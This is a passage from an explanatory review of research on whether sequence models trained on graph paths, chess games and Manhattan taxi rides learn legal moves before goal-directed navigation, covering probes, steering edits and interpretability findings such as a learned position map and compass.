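Let $N_{i,t,k}$ be the number of times the training data contain a step from $i$ to $k$ on the way to $t$, and let $N_{i,t}$ be the number of steps from $i$ on the way to $t$, whatever the next node. The gradient of the loss for an entry of the first table is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W^M_{i,k}} = -\sum_t N_{i,t,k} + \sum_t N_{i,t}\, p(k \mid i, t).$$

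Gradient descent moves a weight against its gradient, so the first sum, which counts how often the step from $i$ to $k$ occurs in the data, pushes the weight up. The second sum, which measures how often the model predicts that step, pushes it down. If the data contain steps from $i$ but never one to $k$, only the downward push remains, and the weight keeps falling. The weights for real edges don't fall indefinitely, because the upward push exceeds the downward one once they are low enough. $W^M$ therefore comes to separate edges from non-edges.

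The gradient for $W^V_{t,k}$ has the same form, except that it sums over current nodes $i$ instead of targets. The table therefore learns which nodes the training paths enter on their way to $t$. Wang and colleagues call this *observed reachability*. It is narrower than true reachability because it misses pairs of nodes connected only by joining two training paths. It also misses a node that appears only as the source of paths to $t$, because the model never has to predict a move into the source.

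Both omissions matter in the four-node graph. Suppose the training data consist of its three edges, A to B, A to C and B to D, each once as a path of length one. If every weight starts at zero, the model gives each of the four nodes a probability of 0.25. Here are the scores for the next node from A with target D, after one step of gradient descent with step size 1:

| Candidate | A | B | C | D |
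|---|---|---|---|---|
| From current node A ($W^M$) | −0.50 | +0.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| From target D ($W^V$) | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | +0.75 |
| Total | −0.75 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |

The correct move is to B, but moves to B, C and D score equally. The move to C is valid but leads to a dead end, and the move to D would be a misstep. Moving to D scores well because a training path to D enters D itself. The edge from B to D is in the data, but it does not raise B's score because the only training path that uses it starts at B.

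When A is the current node and D is the target, B and C stay tied however long the model trains on the same three paths. Those paths provide equal evidence for both moves from A in $W^M$, and no evidence in $W^V$ that B is better than C for reaching D. If we add the path A, B, D to the training data, the table for target D also records B. One step from zero then gives B a total of +1.50 and a probability of about 64%, up from 30%, but the model no longer has to infer the route because the training data contain it.

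Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in practice. In a simplified model trained on a ten-node graph, $W^M$ matched the edges, and $W^V$ matched only the observed pairs. They then trained ordinary transformers on graphs of 100 to 500 nodes. In the one-layer models for 100 and 200 nodes, attention settled almost entirely on the target, as the theory assumes. The weights for reachable pairs that were never observed were nearly the same as those for unreachable pairs. When connecting a source to a target required joining several training segments, accuracy was much lower in most cases, even with six layers and six heads.

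This seems to conflict with Khona and colleagues' report that their model joins segments from different training paths to solve new pairs. Their model may generalise better because it must represent many nodes with a limited number of dimensions, so what it learns about one pair also applies to similar pairs. In their one-layer version, about 20 dimensions were enough for a 200-node graph. But Wang and colleagues' larger graphs also had more nodes than dimensions, so this is at most part of the explanation. The training sets also differ, and Khona and colleagues do not give separate scores for pairs that need more joining.

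ALPINE does not show which of the two matrices is learned first. Its main text reports that the gap between edge and non-edge weights widens during training until the model converges, but it compares reachability weights only in trained models. The theorem doesn't settle the order either, because it gives the direction in which each weight moves but not the speed. In the four-node example, both tables begin to change at the first step.

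There is some reason to expect adjacency to form first in a larger graph. With 200 nodes in a fixed order, there are about 1,000 edges to learn but up to 19,900 pairs in which an earlier node might reach a later one. A training path also provides evidence about every edge it uses, whatever its target, whereas it provides evidence about reaching only one target. That would fit the order that Khona and colleagues measured, though neither study tests it. (Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, do report stages when the prompt lists the graph's edges, but these separate one awkward kind of search step from the others, not valid steps from reaching the goal.)

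### Stages of legality in a chess transformer

Models can learn legal moves in stages. In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a model with 270 million parameters to predict the chess engine Stockfish's best move on about 525 million boards. The model could choose any of 1,968 possible moves, whether or not they were legal on a given board, so it had to learn the rules by imitating Stockfish.

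The input is a line of text that gives the contents of every square, whose turn it is, which castling moves remain available and a few other details. The model receives a new description for each position, so it never has to work out where the pieces are from earlier moves, which the Othello model and Karvonen's chess models must do.

For one puzzle with Black to move, Mészáros and colleagues mapped how much probability the model gave to moves from each square. Before training, the probability was roughly even across the board. Partway through, most of it was on Black's own pieces, and the model had also learned that one black pawn couldn't move. By the end, the probability was concentrated on a single knight. This order makes sense because a player must move one of their own pieces in any position. But the maps cover only one board at three points in training, so they are more useful as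 an illustration of a stage than as a measurement of it.

Their other curves average over 1,000 familiar puzzles and 1,000 unfamiliar ones. To create the unfamiliar set, they removed from the training data every board with pieces that a player can get only by promoting a pawn, such as a third queen or a second bishop on squares of the same colour, and then tested the model on puzzles with such boards. They describe this sequence:

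1. The model finds one legal move on familiar boards.
2. It finds one legal move on unfamiliar boards.
3. It begins to identify all the legal moves on familiar boards.
4. It begins to identify all the legal moves on unfamiliar boards.

Most of the change took place within the first million of ten million training steps, and all four curves ended close to 100%.

The gap between predicting one legal move and predicting all of them partly reflects how the two abilities were scored. The score for one legal move depended only on the model's top choice, while the score for all legal moves was the total probability the model gave to legal moves. Suppose the model gives 10% to one legal move and spreads the other 90% thinly over hundreds of illegal ones. It gets full marks on the first score and 10% on the second. The first curve can therefore be far above the second without any change in what the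 model has learned about the rules.

The second score can also overstate how well a model identifies legal moves. A model that put all its probability on one legal move would get 100%, even though it had identified only one of perhaps thirty. Beckmann and colleagues' exact-match test for taxi rides is stricter. The chess model also learns from a single best move per board, so its training does little to reward giving every legal move a noticeable probability.

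The gap between familiar and unfamiliar boards is easier to interpret because the same score applies to both. The model learned to play legally on boards like those in training before it could do so on boards with combinations of pieces it had never seen.

The training curves cover legality but not puzzle solving, so they don't show when the model became good at winning. On familiar puzzles, the finished model's first move was always legal, but it found the complete solution only 58.8% of the time. In Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, 96% of its moves were legal, yet it came last in a tournament against five weakened versions of an engine. These results fit the idea that valid moves are easier to learn than good ones, but final scores don't show which the model learned first.

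Legality in chess also combines separate rules. The piece must be able to move that way, and the move must not leave the player's own king under attack. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, separated these rules by changing how they trained chess models that read only the moves of each game. They left the games intact but removed the training signal for the next move whenever the player to move was in check, which happens on about 7% of boards.

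When the king was in check, a 64-million-parameter model trained in this way gave 48% of its probability to moves that would have been legal if the king were safe, compared with 2% for a model trained on every position. The first model had learned how pieces move but often failed to apply the rule against leaving the king in check. After Marosi and Antal restored the missing signal, the model shifted a third of its probability away from moves that ignored the check within a million tokens. That is 0.9% of the tokens a new model needs to reach a set level of legal play in check.

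Mészáros and colleagues' finished model had the same weakness to a small degree. On the 1,000 unfamiliar puzzles, it made four illegal moves, each of which exposed the king by moving a pinned piece. A single curve for "legal moves" can therefore hide several rules that a model may learn at different times. Marosi and Antal's result shows that a model can learn some rules without others, but they created this gap by withholding part of the training signal, so it doesn't show that models normally learn the rules in this order.

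### When the input already gives the position

Khona and colleagues provide the main evidence that models learn valid steps before they learn to reach goals, because they timed both in the same runs. ALPINE explains how a network could store the two kinds of knowledge separately, and the chess curves show that models learn legality itself in stages. All three are consistent with a general pattern in which a model first learns which moves it can make from a given state and later learns which of those moves serves a distant goal.

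In each of these tasks, however, the input includes the current state. The graph models can read it from the latest node, and the chess model from the description of the board. For a taxi model, the latest token after A1, D3, N, E is E, which reveals little about the taxi's position because a taxi can drive east in almost any part of town. To determine that the taxi is at B2, the model has to combine the origin with every move since, and it has to do so again at the next intersection.

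That extra work could change the order. A graph model can look up the valid steps from the node name it has just read. A taxi model that hasn't yet learned to track its position has no such name, so it would have to learn localisation first or find the legal moves from something less exact. Marosi and Antal's chess models do have to infer the board, but the result above concerns the moves they favour, not when the board became readable in their activations. So the graph and chess results don't show when a model that must infer its position learns to do so, or whether it can already move legally by then.

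## 2024 and 2025: taxi models that make legal turns but seem to lack a map

A taxi model can't read the taxi's position from the latest token, so it has to infer the position from the moves so far. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) created the Manhattan taxi data and trained the first models on them. The models almost always made legal turns, but several tests suggested that they had nothing like an accurate map.

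### Manhattan and its three training sets

The street plan is a graph of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way edges, with a two-way street counting as two. Each edge has one of eight compass directions, and no intersection has two exits in the same direction, so the current intersection and the move together determine where the taxi goes next. The average intersection has just over two exits, so a randomly chosen direction is legal only about 27% of the time, compared with 75% in the sixteen-intersection town.

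Vafa and colleagues built three training sets, all in the format of origin, destination, moves and stop marker:

- *Shortest paths*: 2.9 million rides. The start and end points come from real taxi rides in early 2014, and each route is the shortest by distance.
- *Noisy shortest paths*: 31 million rides. The researchers lengthened streets at random to imitate traffic, and found the shortest routes in 50 such versions of the city.
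- *Random walks*: 91 million rides. Each starts at a random intersection and makes random legal moves, and its destination is simply wherever it ends.

They trained two sizes of transformer on each set and analysed the better one. This was a 12-layer model for shortest paths and a 48-layer model with 1.5 billion parameters for the other two sets. The 48-layer model trained on random walks is the large taxi model whose internals Beckmann and colleagues later examined.

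### Why legal turns are not enough

The researchers first tested whether the models predicted legal moves, by giving each one the beginning of an unseen ride and checking whether its top prediction matched a real street. All three models passed almost every time. A linear probe on the last layer also identified the current intersection in more than 90% of cases.

The models also produced valid routes 96% to 99% of the time for pairs of origin and destination that weren't in the training data. The shortest-paths model found the true shortest route 97% of the time.

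Vafa and colleagues use a variant of Connect-4 to show why next-move legality can mislead. Two players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the grid is full. A move is illegal only if its column is full. A program that always gives every column the same probability, without tracking the board, therefore makes legal moves in more than 99% of positions.

Making legal turns without knowing the location is much harder in Manhattan, so the taxi models must have learned a good deal about where they were. But a test of one move still can't show whether a model distinguishes states with the same legal moves, such as B2 and C2.

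### Two routes to one place, and routes to two places

Looking at longer sequences of moves solves this problem. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result about formal languages, implies that for any two distinct states of a system like this one, some sequence of moves is legal from one and illegal from the other. For example, a taxi at B2 can go east twice and reach D2, but from C2 the second move east would take it out of town.

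The *distinction* metric tests whether a model's predictions reflect such differences. The researchers pick two states, give the model a route to each, and compare the continuations it accepts. The model accepts a continuation if it gives every token in it a probability above 1%. A model that distinguishes B2 from C2 should accept E, E after a route to B2 and reject it after a route to C2. *Recall* is the share of truly distinguishing continuations that the model accepts after the correct state and rejects after the other, and *precision* is the share of the model's distinctions that are correct.

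The *compression* metric tests the reverse. With D3 as the destination, the routes A1, N, E and A1, E, N both lead to B2, so whatever is legal after one is legal after the other. The researchers sample 30 continuations after the first route, $s_1$, and score them after the second, $s_2$. The pair passes only if every token $x_j$ of every continuation satisfies

$$p(x_j \mid s_2, x_1, \ldots, x_{j-1}) > 0.01.$$

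The compression score is, in effect, the share of pairs that pass. These are the results by training set, in per cent:

| Training set | Legal next move | Position probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 3 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortest paths | 100 | 91 | 10 | 35 | 20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 100 | 92 | 5 | 37 | 24 |
| Random walks | 100 | 99 | 50 | 99 | 100 |

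The random-walk model passed the distinction test almost perfectly but failed to compress half the states. Its compression score was 100% when the researchers looked only one move ahead, so the failures come from longer continuations.

This makes the compression score hard to interpret. Thirty continuations of 50 tokens contain 1,500 tokens, and one improbable token makes the pair fail. If each token independently had a 99.9% chance of passing, only 22% of pairs would pass. A low score could therefore come from a model that confuses the two routes at the start, or from one that treats them alike and makes a rare error much later. The Othello model that Li and colleagues trained on random games nevertheless scored 98% for compression, while their championship model scored 0%.

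The scores also depend on the 1% threshold. In a separate set of runs, raising it to 10% lowered the random-walk model's compression score to 16%. Lowering it to one in a million raised the score to 99%, but distinction recall fell to 11% because the model then accepts many illegal continuations. Vafa and colleagues found no threshold at which the model did well on every measure.

The two shortest-path models may also have low distinction scores because they were trained only on efficient routes. Such a model is likely to give a legal but wasteful turn a probability below 1%, and the metric then counts that turn as rejected, even if the model represents the street correctly. The scores for these two models therefore mix knowledge of the streets with a tendency toward short routes.

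### Drawing the map and forcing detours

Vafa and colleagues had each model generate rides between 6,400 random pairs of intersections, then drew a map of the city those rides implied. Their algorithm keeps the real intersections and adds real streets as long as a ride is valid. When a ride includes an illegal move, the algorithm invents a street, choosing an endpoint within a set distance that lets the rest of the ride continue as long as possible.

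If a taxi at B1 goes S and then E, E, E, the algorithm may connect B1 to A1, because three moves east are only possible from column A. The *reconstructed map* then has a street labeled south that actually runs west. The map from the random-walk model was full of such streets, some crossing over other streets like flyovers. About a fifth of that model's rides were invalid.

A few random slips might also spoil a map. To check this, the researchers took correct rides and mislabelled random moves in as many of them as the model had got wrong. The map from these rides looked much more like Manhattan. This is good evidence that the model's errors weren't isolated slips. But it doesn't rule out a model with an accurate map that loses its place. Such a model could make a whole run of moves that are legal from the intersection it represents and wrong for the one where the taxi is. The reconstruction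 turns both kinds of failure into false streets. (According to Beckmann and colleagues, the large taxi model does hold an accurate map and fails mainly because it loses track of its position.)

The *detour test* measures whether a model can recover from an unexpected turn. If the taxi is at B2 on its way to D3 and the model chooses E, the researchers might force it to go W, so that the model has to continue from A2. They forced turns at random moments, always leaving the destination reachable in fewer than 100 moves. In the harder version, they forced the legal move to which the model gave the lowest probability.

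With a 1% chance of a forced move at each step, the share of valid rides from the shortest-paths model fell from 99% to 66%. With a 10% chance, it fell to 6%. The random-walk model still completed 93% of rides with a 50% chance, and 51% with a 75% chance.

The shortest-paths model's training data included no taxis turning away from their destinations, so its collapse is partly due to unfamiliar routes. But a model that tracked its position on a reliable map should cope with such routes, and the researchers were testing for that ability. They concluded that the models were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City".

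### What a model learns most easily

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examines what a trained model learns easily from a little new data, rather than what it outputs or what a probe can read. The paper calls its method an *inductive-bias probe*. Inductive bias is the kind of rule a learner tends to adopt when the data fit several rules.

One of their test worlds is a line of five positions on which a walker can go left, go right or stay. The training sequences list only the moves. After training a model on them, the researchers proceed as follows:

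1. Give each of the five positions a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Train a copy of the model further on 100 sequences, each with the label of the position where it ends.
3. Record the labels that the copy predicts for new sequences.
4. Repeat this with 100 different sets of labels, starting from the original model each time.

If the model readily uses position, two sequences that end at position 3 should get the same label in every repetition. Two that end at different positions should agree only by chance. Write $m_D(x)$ for the label that a copy trained on dataset $D$ predicts for sequence $x$, and $\phi(x)$ for the true state. The two measures are then

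$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(m_D(x) = m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big),$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - P\big(m_D(x) = m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big).$$

Vafa and colleagues rescale both measures so that 0 means no information about the state and 1 means perfect use of it. The measures depend only on whether two states are the same, so changing labels from black and white to mine and yours, for example, has no effect on them, though it made a big difference to the linear probes for Othello.

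On the line, a transformer scored 0.48 for R-IB and 0.68 for D-IB. On Othello it scored 0.70 and 0.62, although 99.9% of its top predictions were legal moves. An identical network without any training on Othello games scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves had made the transformer worse at separating boards in this test. (Legality says little about the line, because staying put is always legal there.)

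The researchers then asked which states the models were merging. They computed the D-IB score separately for pairs of different states that allow the same next moves and for pairs that don't. On the line, for example, positions 2, 3 and 4 all allow every move. The transformer scored 0.63 there for pairs with the same legal moves and 0.71 for the others. On Othello the gap was wider, with scores of 0.46 and 0.63. In both worlds, four other kinds of sequence model also scored lower on pairs with the same legal moves.

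They also fine-tuned an Othello model to output the whole board. Even when the board it produced contained errors, the legal moves on that board often matched those on the real one. The model seemed to recover enough of the board to work out the next moves.

### The case for a substitute, and its limits

These results support a strong argument against inferring a world model from legal moves. If two states allow the same moves, and moves in the training data are chosen at random, the best prediction is the same in both, so the loss at that step doesn't reward telling them apart. Beckmann and colleagues count only 104 distinct sets of legal moves across Manhattan's roughly 4,500 intersections. A model that identified the right set would make legal moves without representing its location, and that gap would show only in tasks that depend on the exact state.

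But a model also has to update its situation after each move, and the set of legal moves isn't enough for that. Merging B2 and C2 doesn't raise the loss on the current prediction but can raise it on the next one, so training gives the model some reason to separate them. A model that grouped situations only by their legal moves would struggle to keep a long ride on the streets.

The random-walk taxi model doesn't fit the argument well either. A model that merged B2 and C2 would accept the same continuations from both and score badly on distinction, but this model scored 99% and 100%. It did poorly on compression, treating routes to the same state differently. The 2025 study didn't test the taxi models, so its finding about merged states can't simply explain why they failed.

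The evidence for grouping also has weaknesses. On the line, pairs of positions with the same legal moves are on average 1.3 steps apart, versus 2.3 for other pairs, so a model that tended to confuse nearby positions would produce a similar gap. Othello boards with the same legal moves may also be more alike in other ways. The D-IB of 0.46 for such boards is well above zero, so the transformer still separated many of them.

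What a model learns easily from 100 examples may differ from what it already represents. Training on Othello games helped the transformer with new tasks that depended on the board, for example raising its accuracy from 75% to 96% at judging which colour had more discs. Li and colleagues' Othello model had also scored nearly perfectly on compression and distinction tests. A model may use the board to choose its moves without relying on it by default when learning an arbitrary new label.

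### A readable board and an illegal move

In chess, researchers have found cases where the board can be read from the model but the model's move is wrong. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, call a model *sound* if it chooses a legal move after every possible legal sequence of moves. One illegal move is enough to show that a model is unsound, so they built opponents that play only legal moves but try to steer the model into an illegal one.

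They tested 24 chess models, trained on six sets of games in four ways. On ordinary test games, the models with the largest training sets made legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time. None of the 24 was sound, and the strongest opponent forced an illegal move from most of them in nearly every game. Models trained on large collections of games by people or chess engines were harder to force into an illegal move, but much less so after a random opening. Like the detour test, this suggests that a high rate of legal moves may depend on staying close to sequences like those in training.

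Balogh and Jelasity also trained linear probes to read the board. One of their opponents tried to provoke illegal moves by making the probe's reading of the board as inaccurate as possible. This opponent often did no better than one that played at random. For the models with the largest training sets, at least 80% of the illegal moves it provoked were also illegal on the board the probe read. So the activations usually contained enough information to rule these moves out, but the models made them anyway. Training a model to predict the board alongside its moves hardly helped.

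They conclude that the decoded board has little causal role in most of these models. That may be too strong, because they read the board only from the last layer. A model could use the board in earlier layers to work out its move and still carry a readable copy to the last layer, where changing it no longer affects the move. Karvonen's edits did change his chess models' moves. The study does show that a readable board doesn't guarantee a legal move.

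### Substitute or stage

Grouping states by their legal moves could be a substitute for a world model. On this reading, a network learns an easy way to make legal predictions, and training then does little to improve its representation of the exact state, which stays patchy however good its moves become.

Grouping intersections by their legal moves could also be a stage in building a map. A network might first learn which intersections allow the same moves and then learn to tell those intersections apart, with traces of the grouping left in the finished model. Beckmann and colleagues take this view of their taxi model and write that a bias towards legal moves can "coexist with real world modeling".

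On both readings, a model can learn legal moves before exact position. If grouping is a substitute for exact position, position should remain hard to read as training continues. If grouping is a stage, the model should gradually come to distinguish intersections with the same legal moves. These studies tested taxi, Othello and chess models that had finished training, so the scores can't show which happened.

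## September 2026: how the taxi model locates itself, finds legal moves and heads for its goal

Beckmann and colleagues developed their measures on the large taxi model, the random-walk model whose reconstructed map was full of false streets. They wanted to know what the finished network represented behind those mistakes. They later used most of the same tests to follow a smaller model through training. The large model's residual stream has 1,600 numbers for each token.

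### Reading and changing the position

The model's estimate of the taxi's position can be read from the residual stream at the latest move by finding the nearest intersection centroid. At layer 18, this gave the right intersection at 99.7% of 201,779 moments in held-out rides, slightly better than a trained linear probe (98.1%). In deeper layers the centroid method becomes less accurate while the probe stays accurate, so the vector still encodes the position but is probably no longer dominated by it.

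A high average can hide a few intersections that the model never gets right, so they also scored each intersection separately. Of the 4,497 intersections that came up in another 6,000 rides, 99.6% were decoded correctly at least 90% of the time, and the worst was decoded correctly 77.8% of the time. The share of intersections that met this 90% threshold is the position score they later tracked over training.

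The position edit tests whether the model uses the position that the centroids read out. In the earlier example, the taxi stands at B3 with its goal at C3. The edit moves its encoded position to C2, so the way to the goal becomes north instead of east. Beckmann and colleagues made this edit at layer 11, with both centroid directions at 1.5 times their normal strength. They counted the edit as a success only if the correct move then scored higher than every other move and the stop marker. North is also legal at B3, but it leads to B4, so a model that still placed the taxi at B3 would probably not choose it.

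On 200 such scenes in Manhattan, the edit succeeded 93.0% of the time. The model never chose that move without an edit, and chose it 8.0% of the time when the edit used randomly chosen intersections. Edits using directions from a trained probe succeeded at most 59.0% of the time, although the probe reads position almost as well.

Beckmann and colleagues chose the layer and strength of the edit using those 200 scenes, so their larger evaluation is a fairer test. It covers all 24,877 scenes that fit the design and 4,202 different target intersections. The edit worked in more than half the scenes for 94.0% of the targets, and in every scene for 65.8%. It raised the correct move's average probability from 10.0% to 56.9%. This is strong evidence that the encoded position steers the next move, at least when the goal is one move away.

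### Keeping track over a long ride

A model can work out where a taxi is after thirty moves by adding up all the moves from the origin, or by applying the latest move to the previous position. A transformer can use the second method because attention gives each token access to the residual streams of earlier tokens, which already encode the taxi's earlier positions.

To see how much the model relies on them, Beckmann and colleagues erased the position information from the past. They took the few hundred dimensions in which the intersection directions mostly lie, and at each earlier move replaced that part of the stream with the average for the same kind of move (all moves north, say). They left the origin, the destination and the latest move alone, and reran the model for the latest move only. These are the results on rides of 27 to 34 moves:

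| Past positions left in place | Current position decoded correctly |
|---|---|
| All | 99.8% |
| Last twenty | 99.2% |
| Last six | 91.7% |
| Last one | 60.0% |
| None | 14.8% |

Erasing the same number of randomly chosen dimensions had no effect, so the damage comes from losing the positions, not from altering the stream in general. Beckmann and colleagues call this reliance on recent positions a *look-back window*.

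The model can also locate the taxi by working forward from the origin, but only over short distances. With every past position erased, it located the taxi 69.2% of the time after two to four moves and 14.2% of the time after 43 to 60 moves.

To compute its position, the taxi model must somewhere cover several moves in one step. If each token only took the position from the one before and moved it along one street, every move would use up a layer, because a token at layer 18 can only use what earlier tokens had computed by layer 17. Starting from the origin, this process would cover at most 18 moves by layer 18, but the model correctly decodes much longer rides. Covering several moves at once also fits the finding that the model does much better with six past positions than with one.

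### Reading the legal moves

The model's last operation turns the residual stream into a score for every token, called a *logit*, and then turns the logits into probabilities. Applying the same operation at an earlier layer suggests which tokens the model ranks highest at that depth. This method is called the *logit lens*, and *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020) tried it on the language model GPT-2.

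Beckmann and colleagues applied it to the intersection centroids. A centroid averages over many rides with different goals, so the output roughly reflects what the location alone implies about the next move. They counted every direction with more than 1% probability as legal. At layer 31, the resulting set matched the street plan exactly for 99.4% of intersections. The large model also scored 99.4% with the 3% threshold they used for comparing models and for the training run.

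Two intersections with identical centroids could both pass this test if they allow the same moves. The score also measures only average vectors, so a model can score almost perfectly and still make an illegal move when its activations on a particular ride differ from the average.

Much of the information about legal moves is present before layer 31. At layer 18, a linear probe trained on four fifths of the intersections identified legal moves at the remaining fifth with an F1 score of 0.989, where 1 means no missed moves and no false ones. The logit lens reached only 0.937 at that layer, presumably because later layers still have to convert the information into the form the output uses.

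An intervention confirms that the encoded position affects which moves the model treats as legal. At 400 moments well into a ride, the researchers pushed the residual stream towards a wrong intersection whose representation was already faintly active. At the strongest setting, the model's top move became illegal in 48% of cases, and every one of those moves was legal at the wrong intersection. Pushing in a random direction made the top move illegal in 12%.

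### Two tests of where streets lead

To have a map, the model must know where each exit leads as well as which exits exist. Beckmann and colleagues tested this knowledge in two ways, by changing the activations and by only reading them.

In the *street steering test*, they insert an intersection into the model's activations, give the model a move and measure which intersection's direction grows most. If they insert B2 and the move is E, the direction for C2 should grow most. To keep any real ride from influencing the result, they replace the origin, the destination and the preceding position with average activations, then add the direction for B2 at every layer from 1 to 18. At the following token, they rank all 4,516 intersection directions by how much each has grown.

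Across 8,934 streets, the correct next intersection ranked first 76.6% of the time and in the top five 93.3% of the time. The first figure is more informative because the tested intersections have only two or three exits on average. A model that merely activated all the neighbours of B2 would usually get the right one into the top five, but picking one of those neighbours at random would put it first only about 43% of the time.

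The *street probing test* leaves the model alone. The researchers record the residual stream on ordinary rides and train eight linear probes, one for each compass direction. The probe for east learns a matrix $W_E$ such that

$$W_E\,(h - \bar c) \approx c_v - \bar c,$$

where $v$ is the intersection to which a move east would lead. The nearest of the 4,516 intersection directions is the probe's answer. They ask about every available exit, including those that the taxi doesn't take.

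A probe with this many weights could memorise the street plan, so the researchers kept a quarter of the starting intersections out of its training. At layer 15, the probes identified the right neighbour for 89.2% of queries from those intersections, compared with 0.03% with shuffled targets. The same procedure identified the current intersection with 99.3% accuracy, so difficulty in reading the current position explains few of the errors about neighbours.

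Reading the taxi's coordinates and shifting them a block east may help the probes, but they also need more specific information. Even an $R^2$ of 0.988 for latitude and longitude leaves a typical error of about 11% of the standard deviation across the city, which is too coarse to single out one corner among thousands.

### Building the compass

The next capacity is a sense of where the destination lies. Beckmann and colleagues looked for it by comparing moments at which the goal lay in different directions. A naive comparison would go wrong, because a taxi at the southern tip of Manhattan nearly always has its goal to the north, and the average activation for "goal to the north" would then be partly an average for "taxi in the south". They therefore subtracted each intersection's own average from every activation recorded there. Next they sorted the activations into 16 bins by the bearing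 to the goal, each 22.5° wide, and averaged within each bin. If $\mu_b$ is the average for bin $b$ (after subtracting the overall mean) and $\theta_b$ is the bearing at the bin's centre, the two axes of the compass are

$$v_1 = \sum_b \mu_b \cos\theta_b \quad \text{and} \quad v_2 = \sum_b \mu_b \sin\theta_b.$$

To see why this works, suppose the bin averages lie on a circle (or an ellipse), so that $\mu_b = a\cos\theta_b + d\sin\theta_b$ for two fixed vectors $a$ and $d$. Over 16 evenly spaced bearings the squared cosines add up to 8 and the mixed products cancel, which leaves $v_1 = 8a$ and $v_2 = 8d$. The sums pick out the plane in which the circle lies. After scaling both axes to length one, the researchers read the bearing from a new activation $h$, less its fixed mean, as

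$$\hat\theta = \operatorname{atan2}\big(h^\top v_2,\; h^\top v_1\big).$$

On held-out rides, the median error was 18.1° at layer 16, excluding moments less than three moves from the goal, where the bearing changes quickly. Random guessing would be off by 90° on average.

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reports similar circles inside language models, for days of the week and months of the year. GPT-2 had these circles too, but it did very badly on questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Finding a circle is therefore little evidence that a model uses it, unless someone also tests what happens when the circle is altered.

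Beckmann and colleagues set their model's compass to a chosen bearing at each step and let the model make up to 12 legal moves. The median angle between the chosen bearing and the direction actually travelled was again 18.1°, and the mean was 24.5°. The street grid explains little of this error, since the best endpoint reachable in exactly 12 legal moves was off by a median of only 1.0°. The compass worked best along Manhattan's long axis. They use this steering error to score the compass when comparing models.

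They also removed the compass plane from the stream at layer 18 and let the model drive complete rides of up to 128 moves:

| Distance to the goal at the start (moves) | 3–6 | 7–11 | 12–17 | 18–32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal, compass intact | 100% | 100% | 99% | 94% |
| Reaches the goal, compass removed | 68% | 54% | 38% | 23% |
| Reaches the goal, random plane removed | 100% | 100% | 98% | 94% |
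| Legal moves, compass removed | 99.5% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 99.5% |

Without its compass, the taxi still follows the streets but loses its direction toward the goal. Some of the remaining arrivals are probably luck, because a taxi that starts three to six moves from its goal has 128 moves in which to wander into it. The two nearest distance groups are also small, with 31 and 50 journeys, compared with 466 in the farthest.

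### How legality and direction add up

The output scores combine the two kinds of knowledge. When Beckmann and colleagues applied the logit lens to the centred intersection directions at layer 32, legal moves received logits of around +12 and illegal ones around −4. Probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of these scores, so if nothing else contributed, a legal move would be about $e^{16}$, or nearly nine million, times as likely as an illegal one.

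The compass makes a much smaller difference. Among legal moves, pointing it towards the goal instead of away from it raised the output scores of moves towards the goal by 1.94 relative to moves away from it. This makes a move towards the goal about seven times as likely relative to a move away from it. The intersection directions themselves favoured moves towards the goal by only 0.11.

With rounded numbers one can see what happens when the two pull in different directions. Suppose roadworks close the street between B2 and C2, and a taxi at B2 wants to reach D2, due east:

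| Move | N | S | W | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the intersection | +12 | +12 | +12 | −4 |
| From the compass | 0 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Total | +12 | +12 | +11 | −3 |

North and south each get about 42% of the probability, west gets 16%, and east, where the goal lies but there is no street, gets about one part in eight million. The compass only affects the choice among streets that exist. Khona and colleagues found something similar in their graph model, which also added a term for the available edges to a term for the goal.

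It also explains how the model can still choose legal moves without its compass. Removing the compass changed the highest-scoring legal next move in 33.0% of 2,500 prompts, but the highest-scoring move overall was still legal in all of them.

The model has only a weak preference for moves toward the goal because it learned from random walks. A random walk's destination is just the place where it happened to end, and from far away it does little to predict the next step. On journeys between points 10 to 25 moves apart, the model's successful routes were on average 3.72 times as long as the shortest path.

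### Knowing when to stop

At the destination, the model has no bearing left to follow and must output the stop marker. Beckmann and colleagues found a separate *at-goal feature* for this. They took the same moment of a ride and changed only the destination token, so that the taxi either had arrived or was at least 15 moves away. They then computed the difference between the average activations in the two cases. At layer 20, this direction separated arrival from non-arrival without error on held-out examples. When they added it in the middle of a journey, stopping became the model's most likely output in 98.3% of cases. Adding a random direction of the same size never did this.

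Another direction controls how likely the model is to stop at the goal instead of driving on through it. Adjusting it to make stopping more likely cut the average successful route from 3.72 to 1.26 times the shortest path, while the share of rides that ended at the goal fell only from 94.7% to 88.6%. The model can therefore take much more direct routes than it usually does, and its long detours come partly from a tendency to keep driving.

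### Thousands of intersections in a few hundred dimensions

A space of 1,600 dimensions can hold at most 1,600 directions at right angles to one another, and the researchers had directions for 4,516 intersections, so some must overlap. Storing more features than there are dimensions in this way is called *superposition*. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed it in small networks that learned to compress their inputs. When each feature was rarely active, one network represented five of them in a plane, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

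Storing features along overlapping directions causes *interference*. Neighbouring corners of a pentagon are 72° apart, and $\cos 72° \approx 0.31$, so a reading along one direction picks up 31% of what is stored along the next. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts features as superposed only if a single decoder can still read each of them back to a stated accuracy. The taxi model meets this criterion, since its directions overlap and the nearest centroid identifies nearly all of them. Decoding is easier because a taxi is at only one intersection at a time.

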